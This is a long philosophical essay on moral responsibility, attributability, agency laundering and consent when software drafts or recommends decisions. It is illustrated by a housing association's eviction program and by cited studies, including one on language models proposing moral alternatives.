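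The replies don't fit together well. If the considerations are so evenly balanced that nobody should answer for the result, a lottery is fairer and cheaper. If they call for careful weighing, some ways of weighing are better than others, and whoever chose the weights can reasonably be required to defend them. Danaher's last reply also has a serious problem. The relief depends partly on nobody knowing how the machine decided, which conflicts with Daniels and Sabin's first condition, that anyone can find out the reasons. The tenant who didn't get the flat might accept that nobody is to blame, but he would have less reason to accept that nobody can tell him why he was turned down.

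Most evictions are not tragic in Danaher's sense. A repayment plan would have let the association collect its rent and the cleaner keep his home.

### Sparing people from wrongdoing

In *The value of responsibility gaps in algorithmic decision-making*, Munch, Mainz and Bjerring (2023) argue that a responsibility gap can be a reason to automate a decision, and their argument does not depend on tragedy. For example, a government might introduce a benefit for people with modest means and have to choose between employing officials to process the applications and installing a program that decides alone. Both make the same mistakes equally often, so the same number of applicants lose money they should have had. Munch and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the program creates a responsibility gap. They think this gives the government one reason to prefer the program, because responsibility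 for wrongdoing is bad for the wrongdoer.

Wrongdoers are harmed partly by consequences such as punishment and a guilty conscience. Munch and colleagues believe that doing wrong also harms them apart from any consequences. Imagine your daughter Anna and another girl, Dora, are in hospital after a fight. One attacked the other, who defended herself, and nobody will ever find out who the attacker was. You would still hope, for Anna's sake, that it was not her. If so, having done wrong is bad for a person even if nobody ever blames her and she never feels guilty. This view covers cases that Danaher's argument does not. Two recruiters who reject black applicants out of racism face no dilemma and feel no burden, but on this view their lives would go better if a program did the work.

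An obvious objection is that officials who decide correctly do something good, and the program would take that from them too. Munch and colleagues suppose that each correct decision adds 10 to the value of an official's life and each wrong one subtracts 10. Officials who are right in only four cases out of ten then average

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2

per decision. The program scores 0, because nobody is responsible for what it does, so the program is better. But on the same assumptions, officials do better than the program whenever they are right more than half the time. If they are right in 19 cases out of 20, they average +9.

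Munch and colleagues also doubt that right and wrong decisions weigh the same. It seems better to judge two job applications correctly than to judge three correctly and reject a fourth out of racial prejudice, though both total 20 if a right decision counts as 10 and a wrong one as minus 10. That is plausible for prejudice, but if officials are right in 19 cases out of 20, a wrong decision would have to weigh more than nineteen times as much as a right one before the program scored higher than they did. An ordinary careless mistake probably doesn't weigh that much.

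Munch and colleagues accept that it may be paternalistic to take work away from doctors, for example, for the good of the doctors' own moral record. They claim only to have found one consideration among many, and that modest claim is hard to refute. But it leaves out the applicants. Munch and colleagues themselves say that knowing who was responsible for a mistake lets people punish the right person, prevent a repetition, compensate the victim and explain what happened. Of these, only punishment is a burden the official might want to escape. Unless the government provides the other benefits in some other way, applicants lose them when officials are relieved of responsibility.

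The government may also be responsible. Munch and colleagues set aside whether it would be responsible for creating the gap. But it chose the program knowing that some applicants would wrongly lose money and have nobody to hold responsible. Jiang and Naumov would call the government second-order responsible.

Both arguments require the person to leave the procedure altogether. A housing manager who signs what a program recommends gets none of the relief that Danaher describes, because the tenant's letter still comes from her. She also still risks the wrongdoing that Munch and colleagues would protect her from, and she knows less about each decision than if she had worked through the file herself.

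## Is the choice still the owner's when a tool has drawn up the options?

A housing manager who signs whatever the program recommends can still be to blame for a bad result, for instance because she should have telephoned the tenant. In Watson's sense, a choice is attributable to her if it expresses her own values. She can meet every condition for blame even when the choice isn't attributable to her because the values behind it came from the software. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap.

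### Susan's shortlist

Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter with one job to offer and many applications. On her own, she would look for gender balance and diversity, though she sometimes puts team spirit or specialist skills first. She likes a good work ethic but is wary of workaholics. Because she is short of time, she uses a program that ranks the applicants by useful skills and recommends a few. She knows roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or treats an applicant's stated commitment to diversity. If she follows its recommendations, she makes the decision, but it is less hers than if she had understood and endorsed those weights.

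Zeiser defines the gap as occurring when a tool presupposes values that significantly influence a decision and the person using it has not endorsed them as her own. The gap comes in degrees and can occur without any mistake. The program may have accurate data on every applicant and still favor people Susan would have passed over. Zeiser thinks the gap remains even if the program happens to reward what Susan values, because she had no insight into what it was rewarding, so the decision still fails to express her agency.

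That last claim is the most disputable. Zeiser compares it with implicit bias, where we more readily attribute biased conduct to someone who would endorse the bias on learning of it than to someone who would be appalled. By that test a lucky match ought to be enough, since Susan would endorse the program's weights if she saw them. Zeiser asks for more, which seems right mainly because Susan should be able to answer for her choice. If a rejected applicant asks her why he lost, she can't tell him, even if she would have been happy to give the true reason.

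A housing manager's choices may still be her own even if an earlier office taught her to be harsh, since nobody chooses her values from scratch. That training changed what she thinks about debtors, so when she looks at two unanswered letters, she finds them damning and would say so. A program that weighs the letters for her, by contrast, changes the result without changing her opinions.

### Advice and information

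The gap is easiest to see with what Zeiser calls prescriptive tools, which recommend an action. The association's program is one, because it marks an option in each file as recommended. Recommending an action requires an aim, some acceptable means and a way of weighing costs. Zeiser describes a neural network that learned from doctors' past decisions to predict which treatment a doctor would choose for a given breast cancer patient. A doctor deciding what she should do can read its probabilities as recommendations, but they are based on what other doctors did and don't show her what those doctors cared about.

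Descriptive tools supply information and leave the action to the user. If a program classifies a mole as potentially cancerous, the doctor still has to decide whether to remove it, watch it or leave it alone. But the information itself depends partly on value judgements, because somebody had to decide what to measure, which data to collect and which errors to tolerate. Zeiser cites a study by Buolamwini and Gebru, who found that commercial programs for classifying faces by gender did worst on women with darker skin, largely because the training data were unrepresentative. Anyone collecting better data has to decide what a representative set of faces would be, and that is partly a moral question.

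Suppose the association stops recommending options and has the program mark some tenants "high risk", meaning that a repayment plan would probably fail. How probable is probable enough? The answer depends on how bad two errors are. Let E be the harm of taking a tenant to court who would have kept to a plan, and P the harm of giving a plan to a tenant who then breaks it. If a plan has probability p of failing, court action does less expected harm when

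(1 − p) × E < p × P, which means p > E / (E + P).

A supplier who thinks the two errors equally bad will set the threshold for "high risk" at 1/2. A manager who thinks a needless eviction four times as bad would set it at 4/5. A tenant whose plan has a 60 per cent chance of failing is "high risk" by the supplier's standard but not the manager's, even though they agree on the facts. The manager sees only the label and will probably take it for a fact about the tenant.

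Zeiser accepts that some of this is unavoidable, since every doctor relies on studies she did not run. He thinks machine learning makes it worse because its designers make value judgements at many steps, often by intuition.

### Three remedies in the housing office

Zeiser suggests three remedies: let the user endorse the tool's values, let her adjust them, or use a tool that leaves the values to her.

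The manager has to know the program's values before she can endorse them. If the supplier explains that missed payments in the past year count most and that a tenant's present job counts for nothing, she can accept the recommendation for a tenant who has a steady income and never pays, and reject it for the cleaner. Many technical explanations are less helpful. A heat map over a medical image shows which region influenced the result, but the doctor still has to judge whether it was reasonable to rely on that region. Zeiser thinks it may be better, where possible, to use tools that people can understand from the outset. Endorsement also takes time, and a manager with four minutes for each file will accept the program's values without examining them.

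If she sees the values and disagrees with them, she needs the second remedy. Zeiser borrows a scale of assistants from Gal that runs from programs that carry out the user's stated preferences, through programs that offer a menu of preferences, to programs that predict her preferences from her data. The first two make the decision more attributable to her, because she has picked the values herself. In the housing office, however, adjustable weights mean that two tenants with the same history can get different recommendations depending on which manager handles their files, and treating like cases alike was one of the main reasons for having a procedure. It is also unclear that her personal values should count for so much, since the board is entitled to decide how bad a needless eviction is. A manager who knows and applies the board's weights shares the decision with the board rather than losing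 it to a machine, and tenants can ask the board to defend its part. Zeiser concentrates on the individual decision-maker and says little about values that an organisation properly sets for its staff.

The third remedy is for the association to drop both the recommendation and the label and put the estimate itself in the file, for example that a plan has a 60 per cent chance of failing, with a note that the figure ignores the tenant's current work. The manager would then have to weigh the two errors herself. Some of the supplier's judgement would remain, because somebody still decided what counts as failure, such as whether a tenant fails if he misses two instalments while changing jobs and then pays everything. This still seems the best of the three remedies for the housing office, since it is cheap and the manager can see from it what to ask on the telephone, but it leaves the list of options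 unchanged.

### Whoever writes the shortlist

Researchers often describe consumer choice in two stages. A shopper first narrows the market to a few products, then compares them. Older models assume that shoppers do the narrowing themselves. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) notes that online platforms can now do much of it for them through ranking, filtering and sponsored placement. In a decision procedure, a tool that generates the options can narrow the choice in the same way, and the owner may never learn what it left out.

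Suppose there are five things the association could do about a tenant in arrears, and the manager would rank them like this:

1. help him claim benefits he has missed
2. agree a repayment plan
3. collect the rent straight from his wages
4. move him to a cheaper home
5. take him to court

The program shortlists the two options she ranks last out of five. She compares them honestly and chooses to move him, her fourth choice. An auditor who checked her decisions against her own ranking would find that she always picked the better of the options she was given.

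There are ten possible shortlists of two and ten of three. If she always chooses faithfully, this is where they lead:

| She ends up with | Shortlists of two | Shortlists of three |
|---|---|---|
| her first choice | 4 | 6 |
| her second | 3 | 3 |
| her third | 2 | 1 |
| her fourth | 1 | 0 |
| her fifth | 0 | 0 |

Whoever draws up a list of two options can get any result except the one the owner likes least. A list of k options rules out only the k − 1 she likes least. A random list does fairly little harm, since with two options she gets her second choice on average. A list does more harm when it follows a standard at odds with hers. A program that sorted the options by how soon they stop the arrears growing might well put court action and a move at the top, even if nobody intended to steer her.

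By Naumov and Tao's test she is still a decision owner, because she can bring about either of the two results without anyone's agreement. But their theorem takes the possible outcomes as given, and here the program has settled them. (Whether onlookers blame a person less when somebody else has restricted her options is something psychologists have tested.)

It also matters what happens if the manager rejects the whole list. Political scientists model this with an official who wants the largest possible budget and voters who can only accept his figure or fall back on a default. Suppose a voter would like the town to spend 100 million on schools, dislikes overspending and underspending equally, and faces a default of 40 million. She will vote for anything below 160 million. The official can get more when the default is worse for the voter. Likewise, if a file goes to court automatically when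 the manager chooses nothing within a fortnight, she will accept almost any alternative. The association could prevent both problems by letting her write in her own option and by giving her new options when she rejects a list.

### Can a machine find the missing option?

Software can also add options. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) assembled 307 dilemmas with two options each, 156 developed from film plots and 151 about situations that AI systems might face in fields such as healthcare and education. To each they added a compromise, which keeps a main aim from each side, and a reframed option, which changes the problem, for example by involving someone the original options ignored. People with postgraduate training wrote the additions for 164 of the dilemmas. GPT-5, a large language model (the kind of program behind chatbots)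 that OpenAI released in 2025, wrote them for the other 143. Five people and fifteen such models then judged each dilemma.

People chose one of the added options about 60 per cent of the time, and the compromise was the most popular of the four options. This is some evidence that a list of two can leave out a lot. The added options were much less popular in the film dilemmas about safety and security, perhaps because people want a decisive answer when somebody is in danger.

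| Who chose | Picked an addition written by people | Picked an addition written by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60.4% | 62.2% |
| Fifteen models, on average | 41.0% | 82.0% |

The models' apparent preference for machine-written options may partly reflect the dilemmas, because the options added by machines and those added by people belong to different dilemmas. But people chose added options at nearly the same rate in both groups, so a difference between the dilemmas could explain the preference only if it affected the models' choices and hardly affected people's. If the preference is real, an office that used one model to suggest options and another to shortlist them would tend to lose its own staff's suggestions.

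Choi and colleagues also had evaluators compare additions written by people with those written by GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen 3.5, in 100 cases. People's compromises won 29 per cent of their comparisons overall, against 57 or 58 per cent for each model's. People's reframed options won 24 per cent, and the models' won between 54 and 68 per cent. The models had less of an advantage on feasibility. GPT-5 was the best at reframing, but evaluators found its reframed options only about as feasible as people's (44 per cent against 43), and Qwen's did worse than both.

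The options were only about 25 words long and nobody carried them out, so the scores partly measure how well a proposal reads. The people who wrote them also lacked the working knowledge of the situations that a housing officer has. A model could easily suggest checking whether the cleaner had missed out on benefits, but the officer would know whether the benefits office ever replies within eight weeks. It seems sensible to let a model add options to the manager's list but let only the manager remove them.

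### Where was the decision made?

Zeiser reports the philosopher Laura Crompton's concern that decision support can make it hard to find any purely human "decision-points". The cleaner's case has at least four candidates. The supplier decided what counts as a failed plan, the head of housing bought the program, the program marked court action as recommended, and the manager confirmed it. The first two were human decisions, but neither was specifically about the cleaner. The manager's confirmation was, but most of the weighing had been done by then.

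*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) describes a similar gap between where a judgement forms and where someone with authority approves it. The gap is not new, since ministers have always signed what their officials prepared. Important qualifications can disappear along the way. For example, the supplier's statistician may know that the forecasts are poor for people with irregular hours, while the file shows only a mark beside an option.

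One way to tell who made a decision is to look at each person's role. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* separates original decisions, such as writing a guideline, from derivative ones, which apply it. A nurse who correctly follows a flawed guideline has done nothing wrong, and responsibility lies with whoever wrote it. This would clear a clerk whose job was to carry out the program's recommendations, but not the housing manager, whose job is to choose.

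*When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) assumes that people's work and software's output now routinely merge. It describes reviewers of scientific papers who are responsible for assessments they do not really own, and recommends focusing on which judgements need a clear human owner. For the association, this would mean deciding in advance which judgements the manager must make herself, such as whether a tenant's circumstances have changed, instead of trying to work out afterwards how much of each decision was hers.

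### When the owner and the tool disagree

To choose well, the manager may need the program's reasons as well as its recommendation. Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and Speith argued in 2022 that without the reasons she often can't be responsible for the decision. Their example is Herbert, a personnel manager whose company uses an opaque program to screen applicants. The program ranks April low because it is biased against black women. An independent body has accredited it, so Herbert has no reason to suspect bias, and he follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but has no way of knowing that he is discriminating against her. Since people are responsible only for what they could know they were doing, he is not responsible for the discrimination.

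Suppose that Herbert has already read the applications and put April in his top three for good but inconclusive reasons, such as her grades and her work abroad. The program leaves her out. It may be biased or faulty, or it may have detected that people with April's combination of strengths soon leave for better jobs, which would be a good reason to hesitate. Herbert can't tell which, so his choice is arbitrary whether he keeps her or drops her. Baum and colleagues conclude that opaque advice is pointless if it matches Herbert's choice or if his own reasons are conclusive. If it conflicts with his choice and his reasons are inconclusive, it undermines his responsibility just when he might have learned something from it.

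Both halves of the dilemma are too strong. A second opinion that confirms the first is a reason to be more confident, so agreement isn't pointless. When the program disagrees with Herbert, his choice need not be arbitrary if he knows its record. If it has been right in four out of five past disagreements, he has a reason to follow it without knowing why it is right, much as people trust a barometer. But he can't tell from the record whether he would be wronging somebody in this case, and for that he needs the program's reasons.

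Baum and colleagues want the program to give the kind of reasons one colleague would give another, stating which facts counted for and against April and how heavily. Herbert could then see whether he and the program disagree about the facts or about how much they should count. Other kinds of explanation can leave this unclear. Suppose April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university, and the program explains that it would have recommended her if not for the bribe. This could mean that the bribe counts against her character, or only that her Yale degree no longer counts in her favour. Herbert might accept one interpretation and reject the other. Baum and colleagues admit that nobody can get such reasons directly from a neural network. They suggest building a simpler model that closely matches the program's results for applicants like April and explaining that model instead, so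 Herbert would be working with an approximation of the program's reasons.

Even a rough version would help with the cleaner's file. If the manager learned that last year's irregular payments had counted most heavily, she would know to ask whether his hours were still irregular.

The argument may also let people off too easily. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Dina Babushkina holds that people who rely on AI are responsible in the ordinary way, since they remain free and can seek information, unlike someone with a gun to her head. In her example, you must decide whether to take home an animal you cannot see, and a program with a high advertised success rate gives you the likelihood that it is a dog. You don't know that the program recognises wolves by the snow in the background of their photographs. Babushkina thinks acting responsibly includes assessing, before you decide,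 whether such an output is a good reason to believe anything. Accreditation probably does excuse Herbert, but it would not excuse a manager who had never asked how often the forecasts were wrong.

Even a complete set of reasons may not settle the choice. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that reasons weighed against each other do not always favour a single option. A program that recommends one anyway hides from the manager that there was a choice to make. Her own values matter most in these cases, so it would be better for the program to show her that the options are equally well supported.

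### Hiding behind the tool

So far everyone has used the tool in good faith. But people can also use one as a cover, which is the charge of agency laundering that Danaher had to answer. Rubel, Castro and Pham, in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, explain it with an example that involves no software. The chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but does not want to face the colleagues who teach it. She appoints a committee of people she knows will vote to abolish it, and when the teachers complain, she replies that the committee decided. The example meets all five of their conditions:

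1. She is morally responsible for the matter, here the curriculum.
2. She gives something else, here the committee, a part in causing the result.
3. She implies that it has some reassuring quality, such as neutrality.
4. This obscures her own part in causing the result.
5. She therefore fails to account properly for something she is responsible for.

The fifth condition separates laundering from honest delegation. Suppose another chair also wants to abolish the subject and knows that any committee would abolish it, but refers the question to one because she believes in departmental democracy. The first three conditions hold, and perhaps the fourth, but she only has to account for setting up the committee, and she can do that truthfully. In the housing association, a head of housing who bought the program after a fair trial could defend the purchase. One who bought it because it nearly always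 recommended court action, and then told tenants that an objective system had assessed them, would be laundering.

Rubel and colleagues describe how the Houston school district used a commercial program to estimate from test results how much each teacher had contributed to pupils' progress. In the first three years, the district got rid of 20 to 25 per cent of the teachers whom the program rated ineffective. It told teachers that it would not correct an individual score once the analysis was complete, because that would mean paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. The district defended the program as a reliable measure of pupils' progress. But Rubel and colleagues point out that a pupil's progress is not the same as a teacher's contribution to it, so the dismissed teachers got a faulty account of why they had lost their jobs.

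Rubel and colleagues' counterexample is the sentencing of Eric Loomis in Wisconsin, where the judge mentioned a risk score from a program called COMPAS. The state's supreme court let the sentence stand because the judge had given independent reasons for it, but barred courts from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Rubel and colleagues think this keeps responsibility with the judge. They allow that he might have found his reasons after seeing the score, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell. A judge or housing manager who forms a view before looking at the score is better protected against this.

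On this account, someone can launder without meaning to. Rubel and colleagues say their verdict on Facebook stands even if the company was merely negligent about the advertising categories its software produced. Money launderers know what they are doing, so the name fits a careless organisation badly, and a careless one usually deserves less blame. But the broad definition helps the tenant, who needs to show only that nobody gave him a proper account, not that anybody planned it. It also applies to some claims of a responsibility gap. If a company sells a learning toy without testing whether it can knock over a toddler, then says nobody could have foreseen what the toy would learn, that excuse is itself laundering.

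### Bearing the weight

Suppose that the program is accurate, its reasons are open and nobody is using it to avoid responsibility. Susienka (2026), in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, argues that leaving some decisions to a machine would still be an injustice, even if human experts agreed with every one of them. She means decisions that deeply affect someone's life and are made by people who already have duties to that person, as a judge has to a defendant or a doctor to a patient.

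Susienka bases her argument on what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect people are entitled to simply as moral agents. She thinks it requires someone to understand what the decision means for this particular person's life, and to endorse it and carry it out with that in mind. She calls this bearing the moral weight. Software cannot do it, she argues, because it lacks self-awareness and does not share the vulnerability from which compassion comes. Its judgements are also about people who resemble the defendant in certain respects, but he deserves a judgement about his own case. A society that automates sentencing may also stop asking whether its punishments are right, a question judges keep facing when they have to pass sentences themselves.

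Susienka doubts that it would be enough for a person simply to sign what the machine decides. She expects people under pressure to override the machine rarely, and she quotes the legal scholar Karen Yeung's warning that such people become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for a system they only partly control.

The strongest objection to a right to a human decision is that people may make more mistakes than machines. Susienka compares a human being and a machine that reach the same conclusions, but their conclusions may differ. If managers wrongly evicted five tenants in every hundred cases and a program only two, insisting on managers would mean three more wrongful evictions so that every tenant could meet someone who recognised him. Those three tenants would probably not feel respected. Susienka concedes that a machine may sometimes be the best option all things considered, so her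 argument shows that something is lost when a machine decides, but not that this loss always outweighs the harm of the extra mistakes.

She also concedes that some people might prefer a machine, for example because courts have treated them with prejudice, and that perhaps nobody should stop them. This fits her argument if recognition is owed to the defendant, since people can give up what others owe them. It fits less well with her concern for the judge and for society, which the defendant cannot waive.

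Her standard is also hard for people to meet. A manager with four minutes for a file bears hardly any weight, whether or not a program helped her. To meet the standard, the association would have to give her time to learn who the tenant is and what he stands to lose, though she could still use the program's forecast. If a tenant then said he trusted the program more than her, Susienka's concession suggests that the manager should take his wish seriously.

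## What does the consent of stakeholders change?

A tenant who would rather have a program decide his case gives up something that, on Susienka's view, the association owes him. People do something similar whenever they consent. According to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, competent adults who consent permit acts that would otherwise violate their rights. For example, a surgeon seriously wrongs a stranger by cutting him open, but not a patient who has agreed to the operation.

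Consent covers only what the person agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes consent as agreeing to let someone do a thing to you "under a certain description". A man who lets a doctor examine him for cancer has not agreed to let her students watch. Tenants who agree that the association may take people to court over eight weeks' arrears have not agreed that it may sue someone who owes nothing.

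### Could the tenant have consented?

Consent counts only if the person is competent, has the relevant information and is free to refuse. Most tenants are competent. A tenant who is too depressed to open his post may not be, and then a proxy, such as a relative, has to decide for him.

It is harder to say how much information consent requires, since nobody can know everything about a decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three legal standards for what a doctor must tell a patient: what doctors customarily mention, what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, or what this particular patient would find pertinent, given her own aims. A reasonable tenant would want to know about the eight-week threshold, what happens after it, and how often the files are wrong. The association has never measured the error rate. Consent can be valid despite ignorance,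 as when patients agree to a new drug whose side effects nobody has discovered yet, but the association could have estimated its error rate by comparing a few hundred accounts with the bank statements.

Philosophers disagree about whether consent requires a person to understand what he has been told. T. M. Scanlon argued that in many areas of life a proper opportunity to choose well is enough. On this view, a tenant who throws away a clear two-page leaflet has had that opportunity, but one who receives forty pages in a language he reads badly has not.

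The tenant does not meet the last condition, because once the manager has chosen court action he cannot stop it by refusing. The association relies on his tenancy agreement and the court, and does not claim that he agreed to the eviction. His lack of consent does not prove that the association wronged him. A hospital may give a kidney to the next patient on the list even if someone further down does not agree to wait, and governments change traffic rules without asking every driver. But the association cannot cite his consent in its defence.

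A tenant's silence after a letter from his landlord doesn't count as consent either. A patient who holds out her arm to a nurse with a needle consents without speaking, because both know what the gesture means. Not answering a landlord's letter has no such agreed meaning, and a tenant who has paid his rent may well ignore the letter because he thinks it is a clerical mistake.

### Accepting a procedure and accepting its result

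The association could still say that the tenant accepted the procedure when he signed the tenancy agreement, and that whoever accepts a fair procedure must accept its result. This is sometimes true. If the two tenants who both need the ground-floor flat agree to toss a coin for it, the loser has no complaint, because he would have kept the flat if he had won and the agreement would have been pointless if either of them could reject the result. An actual agreement is in itself a reason to hold people to its terms. As Ronald Dworkin points out in *The Original Position* (1973), this can be fair even when they misjudged their own interests in signing a contract.

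The principle works for the coin toss because only the toss makes either tenant the right winner. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls contrasts gambling, where any result of a fair game is fair, with a criminal trial, where the jury can follow every rule and still convict an innocent person. The arrears procedure is like the trial because it is supposed to find out a fact, whether a tenant owes eight weeks' rent. Agreeing to a method of finding something out does not commit anyone to accepting a false answer.

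Agreement to the procedure still limits what a tenant can reasonably complain about. A tenant who owes the money, and who accepted the threshold after a fair chance to object, can't reasonably complain that eight weeks is too short when his own file opens. He can complain if the association departed from the procedure, as it did when the rent officer missed the monthly checks. The tenants would have agreed to a procedure that included those checks, just as the two tenants agreed to a toss with an ordinary coin and not a double-headed one.

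### Agreement that nobody gave

Most tenants never think about the arrears procedure, and the association may say that any sensible tenant would have agreed to it if asked. Rawls made the most famous argument of this kind. He imagined people in an "original position" choosing principles of justice without knowing their own talents, tastes or ambitions, and argued that the principles they would choose are the right ones for a real society.

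Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". Suppose we discover in the middle of a poker hand that the deck is a card short. You want to throw the hand in, and I refuse because I am about to win. You may say that I would have agreed to your rule if somebody had suggested it before we started. But I never did agree, and your real argument is that the rule is obviously fair. If I could answer that argument, my imaginary agreement would add nothing to it. Hypothetical agreement can even support the wrong conclusion. Suppose I would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because I didn't know its value. If I discover the value on Tuesday, no court should make me sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday.

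Dworkin accepts that hypothetical consent sometimes matters. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding should ask whether he would agree to a transfusion, because the answer depends on what this man actually wants at the time. A housing manager who can't reach a tenant could ask the tenant's sister whether he would rather move to a cheaper flat than go to court. Her answer would be much better evidence of his wishes than what "any sensible tenant" would want.

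The association might drop the talk of agreement and say that the procedure is in every tenant's interest. Dworkin answers with a distinction between antecedent interest, which depends on the odds when one has to choose, and actual interest, which depends on how things turn out. Before a race it is in my antecedent interest to back the horse that offers the best odds, even if it then loses. Suppose that leaving out a final check of each account saves every tenant 20p a week, or £10.40 a year, and that each year it costs one tenant in 10,000 his home by mistake. If L is what that loss would be worth to a tenant in money, leaving out the check is in his antecedent interest when

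10.40 > L / 10,000, which means L < £104,000.

Many tenants might accept those odds. But accepting them was never in the actual interest of the man who lost his home, and the association now knows who he is. Dworkin argues that the fact that a choice was good for me under great uncertainty is not a good reason to enforce it against me when everyone knows much more. The odds may justify the association's decision to run the risk, but not its refusal to give the man his home back, or another like it, once it has found the mistake.

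Scanlon's own theory of right and wrong asks whether anyone could reasonably reject the principles that would permit an act. It avoids Dworkin's objection because it relies on people's reasons for rejecting a principle and doesn't claim that anyone has agreed to one. A tenant could probably reject a rule that lets the association evict people without checking their accounts, because losing a home is a far heavier burden than paying 20p a week. Those who share Scanlon's approach disagree about whether to compare burdens before or after anyone knows who will bear them, and the answer in this case may depend on which comparison is right.

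David Estlund proposed a different substitute for actual consent, which he calls normative consent. Consent given at gunpoint is void, and Estlund argues that some refusals are void too. In his example, after a crash landing, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured, and he refuses to take orders from her. His refusal was wrong, so Estlund thinks he is under her authority just as if he had agreed. Critics object that the needs of the injured explain his duty without any appeal to consent. Estlund replies that those needs make it wrong to refuse, and that the wrongness of refusing gives her the authority. Edmundson (2011) accepts that actual consent has special virtues, but argues that normative consent shares too few of them to show that citizens must obey a state they never agreed to.

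Even if Estlund is right, the argument doesn't help the association much. It would probably be wrong for a tenant to refuse every arrears procedure, since other tenants would have to cover the unpaid rent, but it would not be wrong to refuse one that never checks whether the debt is real.

### A risk taken knowingly

The owner has the strongest case for passing on responsibility when someone fully consented to a known risk. Suppose the association lets tenants in arrears choose between a fixed repayment plan and a flexible one, in which software sets each instalment by forecasting the tenant's income. The association tells them that one in fifty flexible plans leaves the tenant deeper in debt. A bus driver with variable overtime understands this and chooses the flexible plan, although he could easily have afforded the fixed one. The forecast is wrong, and he ends up owing another £400.

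The driver can't complain that the association exposed him to the risk, but his consent doesn't cover every way the plan could fail. Kiener (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine and the disclosure of risks*, describes American cases in which judges separated the inherent risks of a medical procedure, which doctors have to disclose, from the risk that somebody will carry it out badly. A patient who accepts the risks of an anaesthetic has not agreed to be treated by a drunk anaesthetist. If a clerk entered the driver's wages wrongly, or the supplier knew that one plan in five failed for people with irregular hours, he has as much right to complain as anybody else.

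Even when nothing of that kind happened, the driver has given up only his right to complain, and the association still has to justify the scheme. A neighbour whose rent has gone up to cover bad debts may ask why the association offers plans that fail one time in fifty, and the driver can't tell her, because he doesn't know what else it considered. He has to answer only for his own choice, perhaps to a partner who now shares the debt. Anyone who thinks consent moves responsibility from one person to another is probably confusing giving up a complaint with taking on the duty to justify the scheme.

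Stakeholders can take on the duty to justify a decision by helping to make it. If the tenants formed a cooperative and wrote the arrears rule themselves, they would have to defend it to anyone it harmed. They would owe that defence because they wrote the rule, and would owe it even to members who had voted against it.

### A panel that agrees for everyone

Suppose that the association shows its draft procedure to the tenants' panel, nine people the other tenants elected, and the panel approves it. Has the man who later loses his home consented through his representatives?

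People do let others decide for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry mentions patients who would rather leave key decisions to the medical team or a village elder, and voters, who delegate many decisions to representatives but may not sign away the vote itself. It describes the question of which decisions patients should be able to delegate as complex and under-explored. Delegation seems easiest to accept when the person can take the decision back at any time. The evicted man could not take it back, and he may have voted for someone else or joined the association after the panel met. The panel also differs from a proxy trying to follow the wishes of one unconscious patient, because it speaks for thousands of people who disagree and could speak for themselves.

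The panel's approval is worth more as evidence of fairness than as consent. In *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) distinguish choices that depend on a patient's own values from arrangements that have to be the same for everyone, such as how a hospital sterilises its operating theatres. They think safety and fairness should determine the shared arrangements, with some attention to what patients prefer. The arrears threshold also has to be the same for everyone, so approval from a panel that examined it and asked for figures is some evidence that it is fair. The panel also gives tenants a little control over an organisation that has a great deal of control over them. The evidence is weaker if all nine members pay on time, since they gain from a strict rule and will never be harmed by it.

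The evicted man can ask the panel why it approved a procedure without a final check, and its members owe him an answer. The head of housing still owes him one too, because the panel's approval adds people who must answer to him without releasing anyone. If she replies only that the panel agreed, and she never showed it how often the files were wrong, she is passing off her own decision as the panel's, like the university chair with her committee.

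### Signing or going without

An applicant who has waited three years for a flat will sign almost any tenancy agreement, including one with a clause accepting the arrears procedure. Spector-Bagdady and London describe a similar practice in American hospitals, "front-door consent", which they regard as coerced and often unwitting. Patients sign long forms that they rarely read, and their only choice is to accept or to go without care at that clinic.

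"Coerced" may be too strong. Most philosophers think that coercing someone means, roughly, threatening to leave her much worse off if she refuses than she is now, or than she is entitled to be. By this definition the association coerces a sitting tenant if it tells him to sign a harsh new clause or leave. Unless the applicant was already entitled to a home on better terms, it doesn't coerce him, because refusing the flat would leave him no worse off than he was before the offer.

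Having only terrible alternatives does not by itself make a person's consent invalid. A rich woman who must take an unpleasant drug or die has no decent alternative, yet nobody thinks her doctor should refuse to treat her. Some philosophers think consent can be involuntary without coercion when every alternative is terrible, and give the example of a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky trial. Even if injustice put him in that position, his consent could still be valid. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, American military doctors were right to amputate the legs of patients who agreed, even where builders' neglect of safety rules had caused the injuries.

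The applicant's consent may well be valid, but it does little to justify the clause, because the association wrote it and could have offered the same flat with a fairer one, which he would also have signed. The rich woman's doctor, by contrast, didn't choose the side effects of her drug. The applicant's signature shows that he prefers this flat to none. The fewer alternatives people have, the less their agreement proves about the terms, and the more the association has to justify those terms on other grounds.

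### Must patients know that software advised the doctor?

Doctors and lawyers have argued about consent to automated steps in more detail than anyone else. Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, imagines a man with prostate cancer whose doctor recommends surgery instead of monitoring the tumour. The doctor explains the risks of impotence and incontinence, but not that she relied on a program that analysed his records. In Cohen's view, American law would generally not hold her liable for leaving this out, though there may be exceptions if the patient asks, if the program is especially opaque, if it plays an outsized part in the decision, or if its purpose is to save money. The law professor Sara Gerke took much the same view in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), but noted that courts have decided few cases.

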